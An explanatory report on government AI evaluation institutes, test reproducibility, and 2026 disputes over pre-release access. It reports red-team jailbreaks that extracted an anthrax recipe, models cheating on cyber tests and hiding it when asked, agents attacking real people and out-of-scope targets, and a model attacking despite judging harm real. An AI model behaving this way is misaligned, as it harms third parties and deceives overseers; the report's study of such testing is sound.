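# National AI evaluation institutes: public-interest testing and the reproduction of results across institutions

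## National AI evaluation institutes and what it means to reproduce a test

National AI evaluation institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and Australia followed, and the European Union gave similar work to its AI Office, which is also a regulator. The institutes test models for abilities that might hurt people, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. They also attack the developer's safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from giving such help, to see how well they hold up. Governments act on the results, so it matters whether a second institute testing the same model would get the same ones.

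### What an evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a test with a fixed way of scoring. A hypothetical test might have 200 multiple-choice questions about computer security, each called an item. A program called a harness sends the items to the model one at a time, along with an instruction ("answer with a single letter") and settings such as how random the model's word choices can be. The harness compares each reply with an answer key and saves the results. If the model gets 130 items right, it scores 65%.

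The harness also saves a full log of the run, including every input and output, every call the model made to an outside tool, and every score. The log adds little for multiple-choice questions but matters much more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Older methods of testing an agent that books flights check only for the correct booking at the end, so an agent still passes if it made a huge mistake along the way, which only someone who reads all the steps will notice.

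Much of the institutes' testing is done by red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes one at the British institute in May 2026. Four people asked a chatbot for the ingredients of weaponised anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Such results depend heavily on the attackers' skill. Evaluators use the term elicitation for adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can do, and two teams that do this differently can reach different conclusions about the same model.

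### Why governments began testing

Developers tested their own models before any government did. They chose the questions and decided what to publish, and few officials had the technical knowledge to check the results. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and launched its institute at the same time. The American institute dates from the same month, under President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

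Neither government passed a law to make companies cooperate. Most of the institutes are administrative bodies that a ministry set up inside an existing department or agency, and they test models because developers agree to let them.

| Member | Present name | Host body | Legal footing | Founded | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Cabinet Office | Administrative body | November 2023 | Tests of the most powerful models, often before release |
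| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Administrative body | November 2023 | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assessments of foreign systems; voluntary standards |
| EU | AI Office | European Commission | Regulator | Early 2024 | Enforcement of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
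| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Administrative body | February 2024 | Guidance on evaluation |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Research centre with a government designation | May 2024 | Research on testing |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Administrative body | November 2024 | Research, joint testing, guidance |
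| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Administrative body | November 2024 | Research on risks and testing |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Administrative body | Early 2025 | Coordination of existing public laboratories |
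| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Administrative body | Announced November 2025 | Testing and advice on the voluntary British pattern |

Kenya also takes part in the international network of these bodies, though it had no separate institute when the network began. The EU AI Office can require developers to provide what the others can only request. Britain may move in that direction. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that the government would consider regulation to require testing before release if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In the United States, some lawmakers have drafted bills to give the centre permanent legal standing, but none had passed as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

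### The changes of name

The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. In a statement that month, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers put national security and protecting citizens from crime first. In July 2026 the government divided the science and technology department's functions among other ministries. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. A companion announcement, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, names the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet as its host. The two accounts are consistent because the new office houses the core Cabinet Office functions.

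The American body has changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an acronym that the Canadian institute also uses. Investing News Network saw a sharp break with the Biden years, while FedScoop judged the centre's primary role to be "more or less the same". Both were partly right, because the staff kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but Lutnick also gave them new jobs, including looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and guarding American companies against foreign regulation.

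The second change was almost entirely one of wording. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that his order defines the new term as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence. Little else changed in the centre's mandate. Slides from NIST (2025) describe it as industry's main point of contact for testing "commercial AI systems", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name was in use by 12 October 2026, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would soon answer to White House staff. In November the Associated Press reported that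 the centre still had no permanent head.

### The Network

Governments announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and its members first met that November, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have similar institutes, according to the New York Times, but they were not founding members and are not members now.

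In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The new name leaves out "safety", as the new British and American names do. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a turn towards comparable methods of measurement. Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* describes the role as shaping the members' efforts to improve measurement. The role gives Britain no authority over the other members.

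Members want different things from the group. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American aims include practices that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. According to the British account, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods and choices, and report enough for others to replicate the results. They could not agree on how flexible a shared report template should be, and they left open what, if anything, evaluators should share when a method might help someone bring out a dangerous capability. Some members have run joint exercises on the same models.

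### Testing in the public interest

Public-interest testing is publicly funded. The testers have no stake in the product, ask questions that its developer has little reason to ask, and report to governments and the public. The institutes fit this description to varying degrees.

The British institute has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, the New York Times reported. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That limits how many results the centre can check for anyone else.

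The institutes don't sell models, and their staff's bonuses don't depend on launches. But CAISI's mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards, so it has a declared interest in one country's industry, though not in any single company. When CAISI assesses a Chinese model, a second institute's test of that model would be valuable, whether or not the results agreed.

Public testing adds most by addressing questions that companies have less reason to investigate. A company has good reason to find out whether its own chatbot gives away weapon recipes, but much less reason to run the same attack on its rivals' chatbots and compare the results, or to look for hidden backdoors in a foreign competitor's product. The British institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and only an organization that tests all of them could make such a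 finding.

Reporting to the public has been the most fragile of the four. In April 2026 the British institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, six days after the company announced it. In June, White House officials told the American centre to stop issuing public reports while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Staff kept testing for the government. The halt does not seem to have covered every model, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

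### Repetition, reproduction and replication

Running the invented 200-item test again with the same staff, model, harness and settings is a repetition, and it shows how much of a score is due to chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the second run might give 62% where the first gave 65%. If the model had a 65% chance of getting each item right, independently of the others, the score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. This is the most that chance could produce for a model that averages 65%. Real models vary less because they get some items right every time and others wrong every time. A three-point gap between two runs therefore means very little, but a fifteen-point gap means that something changed.

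Repeating a test does not reveal a mistake that the team makes every time. Finding one takes a reproduction, in which a different team runs the same test with the same set-up. For example, the first team may have used an older version of the harness than it reported, or a network fault may have lost some replies, which the harness then marked wrong. A second team working from the written description would get a different score, and comparing the two logs would show where the runs differed. Reproduction also tests the description, because if the second team cannot work out what the first one did, the report needed more detail. Reproduction can still miss a bug in the harness if both teams use it, because their scores will be wrong in the same way.

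Reproduction doesn't reveal a bad test either. If 20 of the 200 entries in the answer key are wrong, a perfect model would score 90% in every repetition and every reproduction. To find the problem, another team has to do a replication, which means measuring the same thing (here, how much the model knows about computer security) with a test of its own. A replication can also expose a model that saw the original items during training and does badly on new ones. If the two tests disagree, they may be measuring different skills, and someone has to go through the items to find out. Agreement between two independent tests is easier to interpret, and it is stronger evidence than any number of re-runs.

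Writers on the subject do not use these words consistently, and some swap the meanings of the last two. When the Network's members ask for reports that let others "replicate" results, they mean something close to what this section calls reproduction.

### Why a model is harder to re-test than a program

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test with another car of the same model. Tests of ordinary software are even easier to reproduce, because a tester who keeps a copy of the exact version can give it the same input years later and will normally get the same output.

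With most advanced models, the developer keeps the only copy and decides who may use it. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic give the American centre access before release under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nobody else can re-run those tests unless the developer agrees. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so an institute that has access only to the public product is testing a different system. Narayan, the British minister, told Reuters that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release. If he is right, eight of the Network's ten members have to wait for the launch.

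By the time a second team repeats a test, the model may have changed. Companies update the system behind a product without changing its name, and they retire old versions. The institutes' own work speeds up these changes, because when the British red team breaks a safeguard, it tells the company, which then tries to fix the weakness. A second team that tries the same attack a month later may fail, but that would not be evidence against the original finding.

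Randomness adds to these problems. The 3.4-point figure comes from an exam with an answer key. An attack that uses thousands of automated prompts has randomness in the prompts as well as the replies, and the people directing it make choices that aren't recorded in any settings file.

Open-weight models avoid part of the problem because their developers publish the parameters. Any institute can download GLM-5.2, keep a copy and test exactly what the Americans tested. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Mythos from the public for fear of what it might do to computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, so the other institutes could not check either country's findings.

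## What the institutes test and what they publish

Institutes without access to Mythos had to rely on UK AISI's April 2026 blog post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which mostly gives results. The evaluation work starts before the developer hands over the model, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains how the institute does it.

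### One test from start to finish

Staff begin with a way someone could cause harm and work out which of a model's abilities would help them do it. To attack a company's computer network, for example, a person has to link dozens of steps across many machines, so testing a model on separate puzzles would not show whether it could carry out the whole attack. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network (a "cyber range") in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimated people would need 20 hours to finish.

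Staff then write down how they will run and score the test. They draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make, and get comments from research directors and outside advisers. UK AISI calls this preregistration and does it mainly to save time, because a model may arrive shortly before its launch. It also makes it harder to change the question to fit the results. The preregistration leaves out the final prompts and settings, which staff can only tune once they have the model, so a second team would need more than the preregistration to reproduce the test.

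UK AISI asks developers for access to the version of a model that the public will get and to a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. It also asks to be able to switch off the safeguards and train the model further. Testing the helpful-only version shows what an attacker could get out of the model if the safeguards failed, and testing the public version shows how hard it is to make them fail. For example, when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, it turned off the filters that block cyberattacks to see what the model would attempt without them. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Another model simulated the outside world, so nobody was harmed.

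Staff then work on elicitation, adjusting prompts and settings and giving the model software that helps it recover from errors. They do this on one set of tasks and test the model on another, because a model tuned on the test itself would score too high. Even so, UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much from a model as a determined attacker would.

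The amount of testing depends on the early results. The plan in 2024 was to start with automated tests that take a few days, move on to one or two weeks of partly manual work if the results looked worrying, and reserve several weeks of expert red-teaming for the most serious cases. Experts usually try each scenario only once, so it is unclear how much of a red-team finding is luck. Automated runs are easier to repeat. Mythos, for example, had ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

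Staff also have to read the logs. In July 2026 UK AISI checked five models for cheating on its cyber tasks and found that all five had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most did not disclose it when asked. Nobody can read every line of a run that used tens of millions of tokens, so the institute has written two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help evaluators find the parts worth reading.

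UK AISI reports its findings to the developer first. It aims to do this before launch, while there is still time to fix problems, but it does not want to reveal its full method to the company. Institute staff use code names for each developer and test, and only people who need the details get them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also lists national security partners and other governments as recipients. The institute publishes only some of its findings.

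### What UK AISI found in its simulated networks

Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" puzzles, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden string. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, a second range built around industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack the machinery.

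A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported new results. Anthropic had supplied a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version of the model saved during training), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own. Cooling Tower is better evidence, because the newer checkpoint finished a range that no model had finished before. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint have the same score, but with so few attempts they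 may still differ a good deal in skill.

At least two sets of results now share the name "Claude Mythos Preview." Without knowing the checkpoint, an institute that repeated the April test and got 6 out of 10 could not tell whether it had tested a better model or been lucky.

UK AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that trend. The estimates are less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and few experts have been timed on them. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, so the test gives little more than a lower limit on its ability.

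The institute needed a harder test, and in December it published UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated research company with much better defences than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to get administrative control of the research part of the network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

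A badly configured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the computers on the outside of the network, so they started further in than UK AISI had intended. A second team using a copy of the range would have had the same fault. The range also had no security staff watching for intruders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections. The result is still a large improvement since April, but it doesn't show that these models can break into well-defended companies.

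In the UK AISI's best-known biology result, non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This kind of study is slow and expensive, but it measures how much the model helps the person using it, which testing the model alone does not.

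### What an outside reader can check

The April and May 2026 posts on Mythos and GPT-5.5 are public. The table shows how much of each test a reader can see.

| | April 2026 post | May 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 10 on The Last Ones; an average of 5 on the puzzles | 10 on each range for the new Mythos checkpoint; no figure for the short tasks |
| Token budget | 100 million on the range; 2.5 or 50 million on the puzzles, by difficulty | 100 million on the ranges; 2.5 million on the short tasks |
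| Spread of results | Lowest and highest run | Lowest and highest run on the range; confidence bands for the short tasks |
| Human comparison | An estimate of 20 hours | Timed experts for over a third of the short tasks, estimates for the rest |
| Exact model version | Name only | "Newer checkpoint", with no identifier |
| State of the safeguards | Missing | Missing |
| Prompts and sampling settings | Missing | Missing, apart from a mention of a simple agent set-up |
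| Items | Missing; a separate paper describes the ranges | Missing; the same paper describes the ranges |
| Logs | Missing | Missing |

The first four rows are enough to judge how far to trust the numbers. For instance, a reader can work out the confidence interval above and see that a larger budget would probably have raised the scores. To reproduce the result, another institute would also need the range itself, the prompts and the right checkpoint, and only Anthropic could supply the checkpoint. The institute could attempt a replication by building its own 32-step network, but any difference in score might then come from the network.

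There are good reasons for some of the gaps. Publishing the puzzles would let developers train on them, and a log of a successful attack would show others how to repeat it. It is harder to see why a report should leave out the randomness setting or whether the safeguards were on, since neither would help an attacker.

The set-up can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. UK AISI used to give models open internet access in some cyber tests, as a real attacker would have. According to its *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge in July 2026. The institute then tightened its internet controls, began monitoring runs as they happened, and ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Comparisons of results from before and after these changes have to account for the different set-ups.

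### Persuasion as a test of a social risk

A test of persuasion is much easier for others to repeat, because the models are commercial products and the test items are conversations with volunteers. One such test, from June 2026, is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at UK AISI, the University of Oxford and other universities. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance.

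In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included the most persuasive members of the public, found through a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

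| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In a second experiment, the coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims than before, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

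Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI won. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6 points. That is good evidence that the advantage came from how much information the AI could present, rather than from special rhetorical skill. It also suggests that the result depends on the medium, since the AI could not deliver 300 words in a second in a spoken debate.

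People sometimes change a survey answer without changing anything else, so the last experiment measured donations. AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The study used only text, and its results on British topics may not hold elsewhere, which is a good reason for another institute to repeat it in its own country.

### What the American centre publishes

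CAISI publishes much less about American models. The only reports on particular American models in NIST's list of the centre's publications are two pre-release tests run jointly with UK AISI in late 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its later assessments of named models cover Chinese systems that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the last assessed jointly with UK AISI. These published reports are a small and unrepresentative part of the more than 40 evaluations it has run.

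It has also published guidance on method, including NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluations. AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse results. Stating the model would make the British figures easier to interpret too.

### The dispute over scope

Critics say that the institutes have narrowed their work to national security and left out harms such as bias against people because of their sex or race. Official documents partly support this criticism. British ministers put national security and crime first when they renamed their institute, and later in 2025 its director welcomed a "clearer, more focused remit". In the United States, NIST tells CAISSI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Bias is not among the examples, though researchers can demonstrate it more easily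 than a biological attack.

The critics can also use the general argument for public testing, because a company has little reason to look for unfair treatment that its customers won't notice. The people treated unfairly may never learn that a model was involved in the decision.

The case for the narrower scope is that a small institute can't test everything, so it makes sense to leave out what others can do. UK AISI argued in 2024 that it should concentrate on the gravest harms, use the government's particular expertise, and avoid repeating what others already do. Working out how someone might build a weapon with a model's help can take secret information about methods and about the people who might try, which a university doesn't have. But a university can send a public chatbot a thousand job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

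That argument is strong for weapons but weaker for bias. Outsiders can test only the finished product after launch, and they can't switch off its filters or ask the developer for its internal results. An institute with early access could find a problem before it harmed anyone.

Since its change of name, UK AISI has published on a broader range of subjects than "security" suggests. Between September 2025 and June 2026, its blog covered whether chatbots misinform voters, why they flatter their users, how they might help with fraud, and whether they admit to being AI when asked. No post from before or after the change, up to late October 2026, has bias or discrimination in its title. The institute's 2024 priorities did include effects on society, by which it meant things like manipulation and bad advice. The critics are right that bias is missing, but in Britain the new name does not seem to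 be the cause.

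## Testing withheld or interrupted in 2026

UK AISI can test a model before launch only if the developer agrees, and until September 2026 the big American developers routinely did. That June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to get both of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most other European governments had no similar access. When Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos in April, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Between July and September, UK AISI had to stop some of its own cyber tests after an accident, and the White House reportedly asked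 two developers to withhold new models from the institute.

### The dispute over access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September. On 9 September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that the company had not given the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had it. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

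The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. Anthropic had said at launch that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1, according to a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. De Zoete added that the institute still got some of the most capable models before release, such as GPT-6 Astra. There is a hint about the reason in Anthropic's launch post, where the company wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more American and international partners, according to a Greek account, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ* ("USA").

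On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its two anonymous sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the report in its public statement.

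*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's story. If so, UK AISI could still have used the launched versions as an ordinary customer, but not the versions with the safeguards off.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, so developers could again share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech in London that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks at the UN General Assembly and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles III hosted in Scotland.

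The evidence for these claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| No organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 at launch | De Zoete, in a published letter |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back | Two anonymous sources who spoke to Politico and one who spoke to Bloomberg |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph; Narayan's public account of the talks fits its report |
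| UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan, in a public speech |
| UK AISI had lost access to more than Mythos 5.1 | Nobody on the record; ministers never confirmed it, as The Indian Express noted |

Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had "blocked" access for testers outside the US. The other accounts describe a request, which a company could have refused at the risk of annoying the White House.

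### Whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were included

Narayan named only one of the models, which came from Google, whereas the reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models, NDTV Profit reported. The American reversal removed an objection but did not oblige either company to share anything.

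OpenAI seems to have cooperated since. UK AISI's December results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, include GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards switched off, which the institute could hardly have tested without OpenAI's help. The results do not establish whether the institute had the model before launch.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. The titles on UK AISI's blog up to 26 October include no test of Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, but this is only weak evidence that no tests took place, because the institute publishes only some of its findings. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reported on 24 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised free use of their models to a new British biosecurity laboratory. Anthropic's relations with the British government were therefore good enough for it to make such an offer, though credits for using a model do not include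 the right to test it before launch.

### American testing first, or both at once

The senior American official justified the request to Politico by saying that the companies are American and that the government wanted to review the models and secure US systems before its partners got them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A model that is good at finding software flaws endangers any network whose owners have not yet fixed them, so it makes some sense for a government to find and fix its own flaws before more people get the model. Each new tester is also another place where something can go wrong, as in the July accident at UK AISI, though the official's quoted remarks do not mention it.

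This argument is strongest for a model that hardly anyone has and much weaker for Opus 5.5, if the request did cover it. Anthropic had already launched Opus 5.5, so keeping it from a close ally's testers would have done little to protect American networks.

The British government replied that the risks cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and the people who defend them also need time to prepare. In April the British government acted on UK AISI's findings about Mythos within days of Anthropic's announcement. A second test can also catch the first team's mistakes. The White House had told the American centre in June to stop issuing public reports, so if only the Americans test a model, the public may learn nothing about the result.

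The two positions conflict only when time is short. If the US finishes testing a month before launch, the UK loses very little by going second. The official told Politico that reviewing every new frontier model first was already US policy, and UK AISI had still tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before release. If he was right, testing in that order had left both countries enough time until Mythos 5.1. But developers often provide models shortly before launch, and a two-week delay could leave enough time for automated tests and too little for expert red-teaming.

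### The July accident and the pause in testing

In a July test by UK AISI, agents acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The harmful actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, stopped the related evaluations, and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models.

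On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real systems during evaluations run by a third party, and it paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models for several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed. Outside testers who get models with reduced cyber safeguards must now keep them on isolated computers with no internet access by default, check the set-up beforehand and watch the model throughout, according to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*.

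Mythos 5.1 came out the day after that announcement. The pause may therefore have left UK AISI with less time than usual to test the model, whatever the White House wanted. But the pause cannot explain why American organisations had the model at launch and British ones did not.

UK AISI only partly interrupted its own testing. It tested GPT-6 Astra around the start of September, five weeks after the accident, and the results it published on 28 September came from a simulation. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and "the work that remains". In August it had promised three main changes. Staff would have to justify internet access for each cyber range, where it had previously been the default. Monitoring software would watch runs live and be able to block actions. Staff would also check that each task could be solved in the intended way, because in some of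 the July runs a faulty prompt had led the agents to believe that it could not.

### Comparing results from before and after

Most of UK AISI's results are unaffected, because it already restricted network access in everything except the cyber ranges. On the ranges, open internet access was part of what it was trying to measure, because a real attacker would have it. If the spring runs of The Last Ones followed this practice, Mythos had open internet access when it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and so did its newer checkpoint when it succeeded in 6 of 10. A model that succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts without internet access might be more capable than either.

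Removing internet access should lower a model's score or leave it unchanged, so a higher score under the new rules is good evidence of a more capable model. A lower score could result from either the loss of access or a less capable model.

Live monitoring complicates scoring. Suppose it stops 2 of 10 runs and the model succeeds in 6 of the other 8. The model's success rate is 60% if the stopped runs count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. An institute has to publish which rule it used, or nobody else can compare the numbers.

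The older results are less reliable in one respect, because one run could affect the next through the internet. During the July exercise, one agent left public messages and accounts online, and later agents found and used them. Those runs were not independent, so the usual confidence intervals, which assume independence, would be too narrow. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, but most of the actions were part of one connected line of activity, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a fresh run would do so. Closing internet access prevents runs from affecting each other in this way.

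UK AISI could measure the effect of the change by running the same model on the same range under both sets of rules. Ten runs under each would be too few. UK AISI would need about 42 under each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30% at the 5% significance level. At $168 a run, the typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the 84 runs would cost about $14,000. Safety is a bigger obstacle than cost, because half of the runs would need the open internet. Using older models would reduce the risk, because the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no harmful actions in their 44 July runs.

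Some evidence already suggests that closed tests can stand in for open ones when measuring bad behaviour, as opposed to skill. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran the July evaluation in simulation at UK AISI. As in the original, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its reasons for thinking so did not hold up. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. But UK AISI ran both tests, so this is not an independent check. In August the institute said it intended to bring in METR, an outside evaluation organisation, to review the accident.

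### How far two cases go

Mythos 5.1 shows that a developer can leave UK AISI out even after years of cooperation. Britain's remedy is diplomacy, whereas the EU has a legal power to demand access. The July accident shows that testing can also stop when both the institute and the developer want it to continue.

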